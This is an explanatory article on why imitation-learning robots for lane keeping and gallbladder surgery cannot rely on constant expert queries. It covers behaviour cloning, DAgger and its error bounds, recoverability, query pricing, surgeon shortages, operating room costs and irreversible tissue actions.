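# Why robots in surgery and driving cannot keep asking a human expert, and what is used instead

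## What an expert query is and why a learning robot needs one

Imitation learning trains a robot from examples of a task instead of hand-written rules. A person does the task while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and the person's actions, and a training program then fits a neural network to the recordings. Researchers applied this approach to driving long before surgery. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) traces it to ALVINN, a small network that Dean Pomerleau built in 1989 to steer a vehicle. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported an imitation-trained robot that completed one stage of gallbladder removal without human help, on eight organs that were outside the body and new to the robot.

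An expert query is a request to an expert for the correct action in a situation that a half-trained robot has reached by its own actions. The two example tasks here are keeping a car in its lane and using a surgical arm to place a clip on the cystic duct, the tube that drains the gallbladder.

### Policies, experts and labels

The *state* is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. For the car, it consists of the car's position in the lane, its heading, its speed and the road ahead. For the arm, it consists of the instrument's position and angle, how far its jaws are open and where the duct is. A robot has only measurements of the state. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, steered a car using images from a single forward camera. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, recorded the views from an endoscope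 and from small cameras on the instruments. For each instrument, they also recorded the tip's position (three numbers), its orientation (four) and the jaw angle (one). Strictly, such measurements are an observation of the state, and they may leave out things that a person at the scene knows, but most authors use "state" for both.

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the state into the next action. For the car, the action is a steering command; for the arm, it is a movement of the tip and jaws. A *learner* is a policy that is still in training and not yet fit to run alone. The *expert* supplies the action to imitate, and is normally a driver or a surgeon but can be a computer program. A *label* is the expert's action for a given state, which the training program treats as the correct answer.

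When a person does the task, their actions serve as the labels, so no one has to add them separately. Bojarski and colleagues read the steering angle from the car's internal data network and paired it with the video frame from the same instant. By March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. Hansen and colleagues had a person at a console guide the arms of a da Vinci surgical robot, and collected more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, totaling about 20 hours.

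*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy on recordings of this kind and on nothing else. Given M pairs of a state s and an expert action a, the program adjusts the weights θ of the policy π to make the average squared error small:

(1/M) Σ ‖a − π_θ(s)‖²

If the driver steered 2 degrees left in a frame and the network outputs 1.5 degrees left, that frame adds 0.25 to the sum. The average covers only recorded frames, so situations the driver never got into don't affect it.

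### How small errors carry the robot off its data

A car's steering determines what its camera records next, so an error in one frame changes the frames that follow. Suppose the driver in the recordings never strayed more than 20 centimetres from the middle of the lane. The cloned policy starts in the middle and at some point steers a fraction of a degree too far to the right. A second or two later the car is 30 centimetres off centre, and the lane markings appear in a part of the image where they rarely appear in the training data. The network must extrapolate, so its next command is likely to be worse, and the car drifts to 50 centimetres. The recordings contain no examples of steering back from there because the driver never had to.

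The clip applier can fail in the same way. If it arrives two millimetres too high, its jaws may cover a stretch of duct that was visible in every demonstration, and the next movement then starts from a view that the demonstrations did not include.

*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states that the learner reaches through its own actions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists ordinary causes of the learner's first mistake: a network too small for the task, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, delay between command and movement, and demonstrators who overshoot or hesitate. The damage builds up afterwards because each mistake makes the next one more likely.

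More recordings of good driving do little about this. Bojarski and colleagues state that human driving alone is insufficient as training data and that a car trained on it would slowly drift off the road. The usual measure of success can also hide the problem, because a policy may reproduce recorded actions closely and still fail when it runs, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. Only a closed-loop test, in which the policy's own actions determine what it meets next, reveals the failure.

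### The DAgger loop

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed what became the textbook remedy. They named it DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation, and it works as a loop:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the current policy and store the states it reaches.
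3. Have the expert label every one of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

If the car drifts to 50 centimetres off course in one round, the data for the next round contain the view from there and the steering a competent driver would apply. After the last round, the user keeps the policy that did best in validation.

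Early policies are poor and can spend a whole round in places that a better policy would never visit. DAgger therefore lets the expert share control. At each time step of round i, the machine executes the expert's action with probability β_i and the learner's with probability 1 − β_i. This is a random switch, and Santana warns against reading the usual notation, β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π_i, where π* is the expert and π_i the learner, as an average of the two actions. If the expert would pass an obstacle on the left and the learner on the right, the car follows one of the two commands at that step. Averaging them could steer it straight into the obstacle.

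The probability β begins at or near 1 and falls. Ross and colleagues tried a geometric decline and a drop to zero after the first round, and found that the drop to zero often worked best. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) ran DAgger on a driving task with β at 0.85 in the first round after cloning and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round, so in the fifth and last round the car still followed the person's command on about 44 percent of steps. Lowering β does not reduce the expert's work, because β determines only who acts. As Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, the expert labels every visited state, whoever acted there.

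Ross and colleagues tested the loop with a human expert on a video game, Super Tux Kart, using a floating track that the kart could fall off. The policy set the steering five times a second, and one lap yielded about 1,000 labels. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because good laps are much alike and contain little information about how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and did not fall at all after fifteen, which took about 15,000 labels in total. The game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, but a crash on a road or an injury to a patient cannot be reset in this way.

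### The classic error bounds

The same paper gives the mathematical case for DAgger. Let T be the number of decisions in the task, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of a policy. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states on the expert's own path. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

At each of T steps, the policy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake, and after that it may keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps, on average half of T. The square comes from multiplying ε, T and T/2, which gives about T²ε/2. Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the cost does grow with the square of T, so a better proof could not remove the square without further assumptions.

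For DAgger, after enough rounds, the bound on the best policy is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

ε_N is the error of the best single policy on the states that all N rounds visited, and u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately after. The proof replaces the learner with the expert one time step at a time. Each of the T replacements changes the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the learner and the expert disagree.

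With illustrative values of one disagreement in 10,000 decisions and u = 10, a car that makes 20 decisions a second has these limits on its extra cost:

| Length of drive | T | Cloning, T²ε | DAgger, uTε (plus a constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 144 | 1.2 |
| 2 minutes | 2,400 | 576 | 2.4 |
| 1 hour | 72,000 | 518,400 | 72 |

Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound for cloning and doubles the bound for DAgger. For the full hour, the cloning bound is uninformative because it exceeds 72,000, the most mistakes possible in 72,000 steps.

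The table favors DAgger by using one error rate for both methods. The learner's own states may be harder to get right than the expert's, in which case ε_N exceeds ε. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is roughly an error surface shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. The linear controller in the kart experiment met that condition, but deep networks generally do not. The theorem further assumes unlimited runs in each round and a number of rounds that grows about in proportion to uT. If the number of runs per round is fixed, the required number of rounds rises to the order of u²T². Gao and colleagues therefore do not treat the bounds as a guarantee of performance on finite data.

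DAgger's advantage over cloning depends mostly on u, which measures how much one wrong action can harm what follows. A driver can bring a car back from 50 centimetres off centre within seconds, so u is small. A surgeon cannot undo a cut through the wrong tube. When one wrong action can spoil everything after it, u approaches T, and the bound for DAgger grows with the square of T, as it does for cloning. Newer theory also narrows the gap by improving the bounds for cloning.

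### How many labels the loop demands

One hour of driving at 20 decisions a second produces 72,000 states. In behaviour cloning, the driver labels them by driving. In DAgger, someone must supply an action for each state, even though the car may be doing something different, and must repeat this for every further hour that a new policy runs. Labelling the recording afterwards at five seconds per state would take 100 hours. The person could instead turn a dummy steering wheel as the car drove, which would take only the hour but give them little or no influence over what the car did.

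Surgical recordings are even denser. Hansen and colleagues recorded 30 moments a second, so their 20 hours of recordings contain more than two million moments, and an average demonstration of about four seconds contains 120. Not every moment needs a label. Bojarski and colleagues' system ran at 30 frames a second, but they trained it on only 10 because frames closer together were too similar to add much. At that rate, the hour of driving still contains 36,000 states.

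### Three kinds of access to an expert

Methods for teaching a robot from a human expert differ in who holds the controls and in which states are labeled with the expert's action. For example, when a car begins to cross the line on its right, either the expert or the robot may be steering, and that state may or may not get a label.

In a *demonstration*, the expert is in control from start to finish. Demonstrations rarely show a recovery from a wrong position, because a good driver does not get into one unless someone sets it up on purpose. Hansen and colleagues did this in surgery by having the operator start some recordings with the instrument in a wrong position and then correct it. These recovery recordings are still demonstrations, since a person was in control throughout.

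When the expert provides a *label at a state the learner reached*, the policy keeps steering. The expert gives the right action, such as steering four degrees to the left, and the state and that action are added to the training data. The car still follows the policy's command and crosses the line, unless the random switch selects the expert's command. DAgger requires this kind of access to the expert at every step.

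In a *takeover*, the expert takes the wheel, steers back to the middle of the lane and then returns control. Kelly and colleagues used takeovers in their human-gated variant of DAgger and kept labels only from the periods when the person had uninterrupted control. The policy's actions before and after each takeover are unlabelled. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) describe the resulting data as a few human corrections among a lot of robot experience, and warn that an uninterrupted action was not necessarily a good one. For example, a person may let a car drive close to the lane line even though they wouldn't recommend it.

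### The case against constant querying

Whether a robot should keep asking an expert depends on how useful the answers are and what it takes to get them. The argument that robots in surgery and driving cannot keep asking has four premises. The first and fourth concern how useful an answer is, and the second and third concern what it takes to get one.

1. *The learner needs labels at states it reaches itself.* The kart experiment supports this. The car of Bojarski and colleagues tells against it. They shifted and rotated recorded images to imitate a car out of position, and computed for each the steering that would bring it back within two seconds. On a typical drive the car then steered itself about 98 percent of the time, leaving out lane changes and turns. The training data needed off-centre views, but no half-trained policy had to go and find them.

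2. *Reaching those states in the real world is dangerous.* DAgger gives an unfinished policy partial or full control of the machine. When Kelly and colleagues trained policies on a real car, the obstacles existed only in simulation, and a safety driver sat watching while a second person gave the commands. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) raises the same objection for robots that fit parts together: the expert must label without full authority over the machine.

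3. *Only a scarce person can label them.* Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. Yet two research assistants without a clinical post, whom a surgical resident had trained, recorded all of their demonstrations. Nor must the expert be human. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues took their labels from a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Li, Qiang and colleagues had a large language model label every step of smaller ones that were learning to repair software, and beat the strongest rival training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points on a standard test. Neither result required a person to answer a single query.

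4. *The person's labels are good enough to be worth the price.* Drivers steer partly by the response they get from the car. Kelly and colleagues argue that people label worse when the machine ignores their commands or obeys them only now and then. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) makes a similar complaint about constant switching between policy and expert: it sets up oscillations in the system, and the expert then struggles to give a useful correction at all.

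## Whether the labels must come from states the learner reaches

In the classic bounds, DAgger looks far better than behaviour cloning on long tasks because the expert labels states that the learner reached. Later theory shows that, under certain conditions, recordings of the expert are as useful as queries. When those conditions fail, the learner usually needs labels for states off the expert's path, but some methods get them without sending the learner there first.

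Newer papers use H for the number of decisions in a task, which was T in the classic bounds. They use μ for what Ross and colleagues called u, the most that one wrong action can worsen the outcome if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

### Recoverability

Suppose a robot is in state s at step h. Let V_h(s) be the total reward that the expert can expect from there to the end of the task. Let Q_h(s, a) be the total if the robot takes action a once and the expert makes every later decision. The *recoverability parameter* μ is the largest possible gap between the two:

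μ = max [V_h(s) − Q_h(s, a)], over all steps h, states s and actions a

A car might make 20 decisions a second and lose one point for every step it spends more than 30 centimetres off centre. If a wrong command pushes it just past that limit and a driver brings it back within half a second, it loses 10 points. But when a lorry is oncoming in the next lane, a wrong command can end the drive. Because μ is a maximum, that one state determines its value for the whole task, so lane keeping has a small μ only if the task excludes such states.

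Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, proved a bound for a version of DAgger that makes the role of μ plain:

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ μ H log|Π| / n

J is now the expected total reward, π_E is the expert and π̂ is the learned policy, so the left side is the reward lost by using the learner instead of the expert. Π is the *policy class*, the set of all policies that training could produce, and |Π| is its size. n is the number of states the expert labels. The full bound has a small extra term for the chance that the guarantee fails. Doubling μ doubles the bound, so the expert must label twice as many states to keep the bound the same.

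These bounds are better for comparing methods than for predicting performance. A network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each has a log|Π| of up to 2.2 million, which would make the right side enormous for any realistic n.

### When recordings are as good as queries

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that cloning can do much better than its classic bound. They trained with the *logarithmic loss*. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and the loss at a recorded state is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. A policy that gave that action 50 percent loses 0.69, and one that gave it 1 percent loses 4.6. As Li and Zhang restate the result, the reward lost by cloning a deterministic expert is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

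R log|Π| / N

where N is the number of complete recorded runs and R is the highest total reward possible in one run. H does not appear. If every step can earn up to one point, then R = H and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. If the only reward is one point for finishing, length drops out altogether.

Suppose a policy would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of runs. The chance that it still matches all N recordings is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). With |Π| candidate policies, the chance that any policy with a departure rate of at least p matches every recording is at most |Π|e^(−pN), which is tiny once p is well above log|Π|/N. A policy that fits every recording therefore departs from the expert in only about log|Π|/N of runs, and it loses at most R in each of them. The classic bound starts from an error rate per step, and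 converting that to a rate per run can make the bound looser by a factor of H. This argument needs no conversion because it counts whole runs from the start.

The same authors proved that, in general, no interactive method can do better when expert labeling is measured in annotated runs. Querying the expert can have an advantage only under a further assumption, such as a small μ, or when labeling is measured differently.

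### Whether the conditions hold on the road and in the operating room

One condition is that the policy shares its parameters across time steps. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) explains that log|Π| does not depend on H when a single network maps states to actions at every step. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H, and the bound is again quadratic in H when R = H. Driving networks normally meet this condition, since the same network handles every frame. A surgical policy can meet it within one task, such as placing a clip. An operation that uses a new network for every stage needs enough data to train each one.

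The policy class must also contain the expert, a condition called *realizability*. This is much harder to satisfy, because experts often know more than the robot can observe. A driver may hear a siren or remember a cyclist the car has just passed, but the network of Bojarski and colleagues received only one image of the road ahead. The driver may therefore brake in one frame and not in another that looks the same, and no function of the image can reproduce both actions. A surgeon may have studied a scan beforehand, or seen the duct before blood covered it. More queries don't solve this, because the surgeon's answer still depends on something the robot cannot observe. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) warn in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that limiting what the learner observes can quickly make a task unsolvable even for DAgger.

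Human experts are not deterministic. Two assistants recorded the demonstrations of Hansen and colleagues, and even one person doesn't place a clip the same way twice. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists extensions of the theory to experts who vary and to experts outside the policy class. For experts outside the class, the guarantee includes a measure of how far outside they are.

A learner's network can also be too small to represent the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated control tasks. The expert network had two layers of 64 units, and the learners had layers of 2 to 64 units. Cloning and DAgger both did well at 64 units and got worse as the learner shrank. A third method, OVI, still did well at the smallest size. Like DAgger, it queries the expert along the learner's own runs, but it learns how good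 each action is instead of copying the expert's choice. A driver's small twitches of the wheel are hard to copy and don't affect the outcome, so a learner like this can ignore them.

Viano and colleagues also proved that this saving requires interaction. They built two-step tasks in which the learner chooses between only two value functions, yet any method using only recordings still needs a number of runs proportional to the number of states. Their proof is probably the best recent theoretical argument for querying, but it supports OVI more than DAgger. Their theory also assumes that the learner observes the full state, so it doesn't apply to the siren or the scan.

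Finally, actions must have the same effects as they did during recording. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car that learned on dry roads and then meets a blizzard. If the new conditions produce states that never occurred in the recordings, even unlimited recordings from the old conditions cannot determine the right action in those states. Their remedy is to compare the policy with several others that fit the recordings equally well, and to halt at the first state where one of them disagrees with it. Choosing these other policies requires recordings of the expert in the new conditions, but the recordings need not include the expert's actions, so dashcam footage would be enough. However, the guarantee covers only what happens before the stop. Pulling over is usually a reasonable way to end a drive, but a surgical arm that halts with a clip half closed creates a problem that a surgeon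 must solve.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues concluded that, when data are unlimited, the severity of covariate shift depends on whether the policy class contains the expert and on which states the expert visits.

In the *easy* regime, the policies the learner can represent include the expert's, so more data drive the error to zero and cloning suffices. Spencer and colleagues found that the field's standard test tasks fall in this regime. With 25 demonstrations, cloning matched the expert's full 500 points at balancing a pole. It scored 4,605 to the expert's 4,487 with HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and its weakest result was 3,353 to 4,186 with Ant, a four-legged robot. They concluded that the tests were too easy to reveal the failures seen on real roads.

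In the *hard* regime, the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's policy, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Recordings of the expert, however many there are, don't show how to recover from those states, so in the worst case error grows quadratically with the length of the task unless the learner can query someone.

Spencer and colleagues call the middle case the *Goldilocks* regime. The learner's policy class still doesn't contain the expert's policy, but the expert visits every state that the learner visits, even if less often. Let K be the largest ratio, across states, of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's, and let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states. The extra cost of cloning is then at most the smaller of HKμε and H²ε. For a one-minute drive with H = 1,200, μ = 10 and ε = 1 in 10,000, the classic limits were 144 for cloning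 and 1.2 for DAgger. If K is 20, the limit for cloning falls to 24. They also showed how to remove K from the limit by using a simulator to find which states the learner visits, then giving more weight to the recorded states that the learner visits often.

Their example of what goes wrong is a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking almost always keeps braking, so a network that receives its own last action as input learns to repeat it. The network predicts the recorded actions very well, but on the road, once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

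Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, but they did not measure K for any real system. The regime seems plausible for lane keeping, since ordinary drivers wander a little and correct themselves. Near-collisions are rare in recordings, so K could be very large there. In the surgical recovery recordings of Hansen and colleagues, the expert in effect visits states that only a learner would otherwise reach. This may be enough to move a task from the hard regime into the Goldilocks regime without any queries to the expert.

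### Continuous actions

The counting argument treats a policy as correct only if it chooses exactly the expert's action. That suits a choice between braking and not braking, but a steering angle or an instrument's movement can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner then cannot be expected to match the expert exactly. From n exact samples of a function whose slope never exceeds 1, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right value at a new point, but in the worst case it will almost never match that value exactly. Rounding the steering to a fixed set of angles makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can itself compound.

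Learning from recordings alone can fail badly even on tasks that look harmless. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of such tasks, in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances die away quickly, whether or not the expert is acting. They proved that for any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from recordings, there is a task in the family where its error in operation is at least about 1.05^H times the error achievable on the recordings, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of moments in a demonstration. An average demonstration in Hansen and colleagues' surgical data has 120 moments, which makes 1.05^H about 350.

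The trouble comes from not knowing how the machine responds to a correction. In a simplified, one-dimensional version, the deviation x from the expert's path changes at each step according to

x_(t+1) = ξρx_t + u_t

where u_t is the learner's correction, ρ is a number above 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The expert stays at x = 0, so the recordings never reveal ξ. A correction that would cancel the deviation for one sign more than doubles it for the other. Among corrections proportional to x, the safest is none at all. If ρ = 1.1, a deviation of 1 millimetre then grows to 117 millimetres in 50 steps.

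One label at a displaced state would reveal the sign, no matter who displaced the machine. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a general version of this. Plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the path and the expert's corrections stabilize the system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) similarly concludes that when noise disturbs the expert's actions during recording, near-optimal imitation does not require repeated queries that adapt to the learner.

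Policies that commit to chunks of several actions at a time can also help. In simulations of the difficult system, the cloned policy's error in operation rose during training even as its error on held-out recordings fell. Policies that used chunks avoided exponential growth in error because the system settled down by itself during each chunk. At 20 decisions a second, a chunk of eight leaves a car without visual correction for 0.4 seconds. The paper also shows that in systems where disturbances grow if nobody acts, error can increase as fast as 2^H for any policy learned from recordings alone, including one that uses chunks.

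It is unclear how closely real machines resemble these constructions. A car with its wheel held slightly off straight does not return to its lane by itself, so it lacks the stability of the first family, but its offset doesn't double at every step either. The growth rates are worst cases, and nobody has measured such a rate for a surgical arm. The objection to Foster and co-authors' result still applies to real machines. The result assumes exact imitation, and that assumption fails for steering and for instrument movements, so the result cannot show that ordinary recordings are enough for either.

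### Buying labels one state at a time

Li and Zhang accept the Foster result but count the expert's work in individual labels instead of whole runs. A DAgger run with every state labelled uses H labels before the policy updates. In their method, STAGGER, the expert labels one randomly chosen state from each run, and the policy updates before the next run. The bound given earlier, μH log|Π|/n, is for STAGGER.

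Let c be the price of one query divided by the price of one recorded state-action pair. Li and Zhang expect c to exceed 1, citing a comparison of labelling methods by Laskey and colleagues. The money for n queries would buy cn/H recorded runs, which gives a cloning bound of RH log|Π|/(cn). Querying has the better guarantee when c is less than R/μ.

The table gives the limits on lost reward, out of a possible 1,200, for an example with one-minute drives. The example uses H = R = 1,200, log|Π| = 100, and a budget of 1,000 recorded drives, or 1.2 million labelled states.

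| Worst single mistake | Cloning | Queries, c = 1 | Queries, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 10 steps (μ = 10) | 120 | 1 | 5 |
| Ruins the whole drive (μ = 1,200) | 120 | 120 | 600 |

When mistakes are easy to correct, querying the expert has an advantage over using recorded states until a query costs 120 times as much as a recorded state. Queries have no advantage when one mistake can ruin the whole task, if they cost more than recorded states.

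Li and Zhang also compared the methods on four simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps, with trained networks as the experts. On several of them, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Li and Zhang acknowledge that the theorem assumes discrete actions, while the actions in these tasks were continuous.

A bigger difficulty for real machines is that the theory does not count the learner's running time. STAGGER takes one label from each run. At c = 5 the budget above allows 240,000 labels, which would mean up to 4,000 hours of driving by an unfinished policy. The 1,000 recorded drives take about 17 hours, all with a competent person at the wheel. The extra hours matter little in a simulator, but on a public road they would be the main drawback, and possibly an unacceptable one.

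### Acts that cannot be undone

Cutting the wrong duct belongs in the second row of the table, because μ is close to R if the reward depends on leaving that duct intact. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for the errors that matter most. This is an inference from the bounds, since none of these papers analyses surgery. It also doesn't prove that DAgger would perform badly, because a bound is only an upper limit and a trained policy might rarely come close to making that cut. But Spencer and colleagues make the same point about tasks that branch sharply between good and bad outcomes, where even the best actions are useless after the first mistake.

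It also matters which states the labels come from. A label given after the learner has cut the wrong tube can teach repair at best. To prevent the cut, the learner needs labels from the moments before it, when the jaws are closing around a tube that might be the wrong one. Ordinary demonstrations include many of those moments with the right tube in the jaws, but very few near misses.

Li and Zhang studied a small artificial task with this structure. An expert drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal, and occasionally moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, and a driver who doesn't know the way out stays there until the run ends. Cloning fails because the expert never enters the rest area, so the recordings don't show how to leave it. A learner that only makes queries fails because its early policies keep going over the cliff before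 reaching much of the road. Li and Zhang proved that a hybrid method, which learns from recordings first and then makes a few queries, can match the expert with far less effort from the expert than either method alone.

The simulation had 200 states on the cliff edge and 1,000 on the slope. Starting with 800 recorded states and actions, the hybrid clearly outperformed both alternatives for the same number of labels. With only 200 recorded, it still had to explore the cliff edge before it could reach the slope safely. A fall only ended the simulated car's current run. A surgical robot could learn from recordings first and queries second only if the recordings covered the dangerous steps almost completely before its first run, leaving the queries for positions from which a surgeon can still recover.

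## What a surgeon's answer costs

Even if a learner asks only about positions from which a surgeon can still recover, a surgeon must be free to answer. In *Teach Me How to Learn*, Gomaa, Feld and colleagues (2023) proposed a continuous feedback loop between a surgical robot and an expert surgeon, who first demonstrates and then judges and corrects what the robot does. This takes up the surgeon's time and, when the robot works on real tissue, uses up tissue as well.

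### Fifty hours of labels for one hour of robot surgery

Suppose a surgical policy runs for one hour and makes 5 decisions a second, passing through 18,000 states. A surgeon then reviews the recording and labels each state with the right next movement. At 10 seconds per label, this takes 50 hours. Five such rounds of DAgger would take 250 hours, more than six working weeks.

The 10-second figure is an assumption and may be too low, because each instrument's label includes a position, an orientation and a jaw angle. Labelling only every tenth state would cut the 50 hours to 5, but might skip an important moment.

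A surgeon who demonstrates the task produces 50 labelled states in the same 10 seconds. Li and Zhang's c, the number of demonstrated labels that take as long as one answer, is therefore 50, and querying has the better guarantee only if the worst single mistake loses less than a fiftieth of the total reward. If every decision earns up to one point, a one-minute task is worth up to 300 points, so the worst mistake must lose less than 6 points, the most that 1.2 seconds of decisions can earn. Backing an instrument away from a duct and approaching again probably takes longer than that. For an hour-long task, the limit is 72 seconds.

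Some of these labels don't need a surgeon, since almost anyone can learn to point out where a thread lies. But deciding whether the tube between the instrument's jaws is the cystic duct takes years of training, and a wrong answer to that question does the most damage.

### How scarce surgeons are

The United States had 28,453 general surgeons treating patients in 2023, according to *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025), a report from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration. The agency projects that in 2038 supply will meet 91 percent of demand for general surgeons, 73 percent for thoracic surgeons and 66 percent for vascular surgeons, according to Becker's *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038*. In 2024 the Association of American Medical Colleges projected a shortage of 10,100 to 19,900 physicians across all surgical specialties by 2036.

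Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast shortage of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030, which looks much too high next to these figures. If the number of general surgeons stayed near its 2023 level and met 91 percent of demand, the gap would be about 3,000.

The shortage is also uneven. Advisory Board's *Which specialties will be hit hardest by the physician shortage?* (2026) cites HRSA's projection that the supply of physicians of all kinds will meet 95 percent of demand in metropolitan areas and 42 percent elsewhere. It also summarizes a study of 224,629 surgeons, in which those with 10 to 14 years of experience were about two and a half times as likely to leave practice as those with five to nine. A laboratory would want labels from surgeons in the more experienced group.

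A well-funded laboratory can still hire one surgeon for six weeks during a national shortage. The shortage matters more if every procedure, instrument and software revision needs its own rounds of labels. Each hour of labelling then takes a surgeon away from patients, and Newman, Tsai and Coffron (2025) warn in *Surgeon Shortage Calls for Action* that patients may already face longer waits and journeys.

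### The price of the room

An operating room costs far more per minute than the surgeon in it. Ashrafi, Maggard-Gibbons and Childers (2026), in *Costs, Charges, and Revenue of Hospital Operating Rooms in California*, analysed the accounts of 278 hospitals for the 2022 fiscal year. A minute of operating room time cost the hospital $57.71 on average, 54 percent more than in 2014. Hospitals charged an average of $295 a minute and collected $66. Because they collected less than a quarter of what they charged, the charge is the wrong number for pricing a robot's query to the surgeon.

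An hour of theatre time in Scotland cost the health service £1,449 at 2022 prices, or about £24 a minute, according to *Intravenous lidocaine for gut function recovery in colonic surgery*, an economic evaluation of a drug trial. A German study, *How much does 1 min in the operating room*, counted only staff costs and put them at €5.63 a minute, including €1.39 for the senior trauma surgeon.

At these prices, the cost depends heavily on when the surgeon answers. If the robot runs for its hour and the surgeon labels the recording at a desk, the room costs about $3,500 at the Californian rate, and the surgeon's 50 hours of labelling cost about €4,200 at the German one. If the robot instead paused at every state until the surgeon answered, the room would be in use for 51 hours, longer than any patient could stay under anaesthetic, and would cost about $177,000.

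Cost alone therefore doesn't rule out labelling afterwards. Research using silicone or organs outside the body costs even less because it doesn't need a staffed operating room.

### Tissue allows one attempt

Once a robot has cut a cystic duct, nobody can restore the duct to its state before the cut, whereas a test driver can return a car to the same junction and position it 50 centimetres off centre as often as the engineers like.

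Ten surgeons can still look at the last image before the cut and each say what the robot should have done. But they cannot put the robot back in that state and test their answers by having it follow them. They also cannot label the steps that would have followed a correct action, because the robot never reached those steps.

Retraining on a task that ends in a cut also needs a fresh organ for every run, because each run uses up a duct. Twenty runs in each of five rounds of DAgger would take 100 organs. Hansen and colleagues recorded thousands of demonstrations on 34 gallbladders, but these had only 34 intact ducts to cut for the first time. STAGGER does worst by this measure because it collects only one label per run, so 1,000 labels would take 1,000 organs. Reversible movements need far fewer organs, since a robot can aim a clip applier at the same duct many times if it stops before the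 jaws close.

Tissue changes even when nobody cuts it. Grasping bruises it, heat from a cutting instrument shrinks it, and an organ outside the body dries out and decays. So a laboratory can't leave an organ on the bench for a week while a surgeon does 50 hours of labeling, then resume where the robot stopped. Silicone lasts, but it doesn't reproduce the mechanics of living tissue, so a surgeon can't use it to judge how hard the robot should pull.

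In the United States, an institution's animal care committee must approve a study on live animals, and the researchers must justify how many animals they will use. That number is hard to give for DAgger because nobody knows in advance how many rounds the policy will need. A study on patients needs approval from an ethics board, and also from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the device poses a significant risk.

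### New anatomy and second opinions

Labels from one patient cover only part of what the robot will encounter in the next. The cystic duct may be long, or so short that a clip barely fits. It may run alongside the main bile duct before joining it. Inflammation can make the structures stick together, and blood can hide them.

It is uncertain how badly this hurts a trained policy. Kim and colleagues' robot handled eight organs that were not in its training data. But a 2026 review by Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, reports that image-recognition models trained at a single site may perform worse when used at other hospitals, with other devices or for other kinds of operation.

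Surgeons can also disagree about the right answer. Before clipping anything in a gallbladder removal, they look for the critical view of safety, which has three criteria: the area around the duct is clear of fat and scar tissue, the lower part of the gallbladder is free of the liver, and exactly two structures lead into the gallbladder. Pescio and colleagues describe research in which networks learned to judge each criterion from still images, and the human raters varied in their judgements. There is much less evidence on whether surgeons would choose the same next movement, but that choice depends partly on the same judgement, because a surgeon who thinks the view is incomplete keeps dissecting instead of placing the clip.

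Disagreement between surgeons sets a minimum on the learner's error. Suppose two surgeons each label a random half of the 18,000 states and would choose differently in 10 percent of them. Even the best deterministic policy then contradicts about 5 percent of the labels, or 900, and more queries don't lower that percentage. Some of those 900 are harmless because either action would do, but the labels don't show which ones. Training with squared error can make matters worse by averaging the two answers, which would leave the clip half closed if one surgeon would close the jaws and the other would keep them open.

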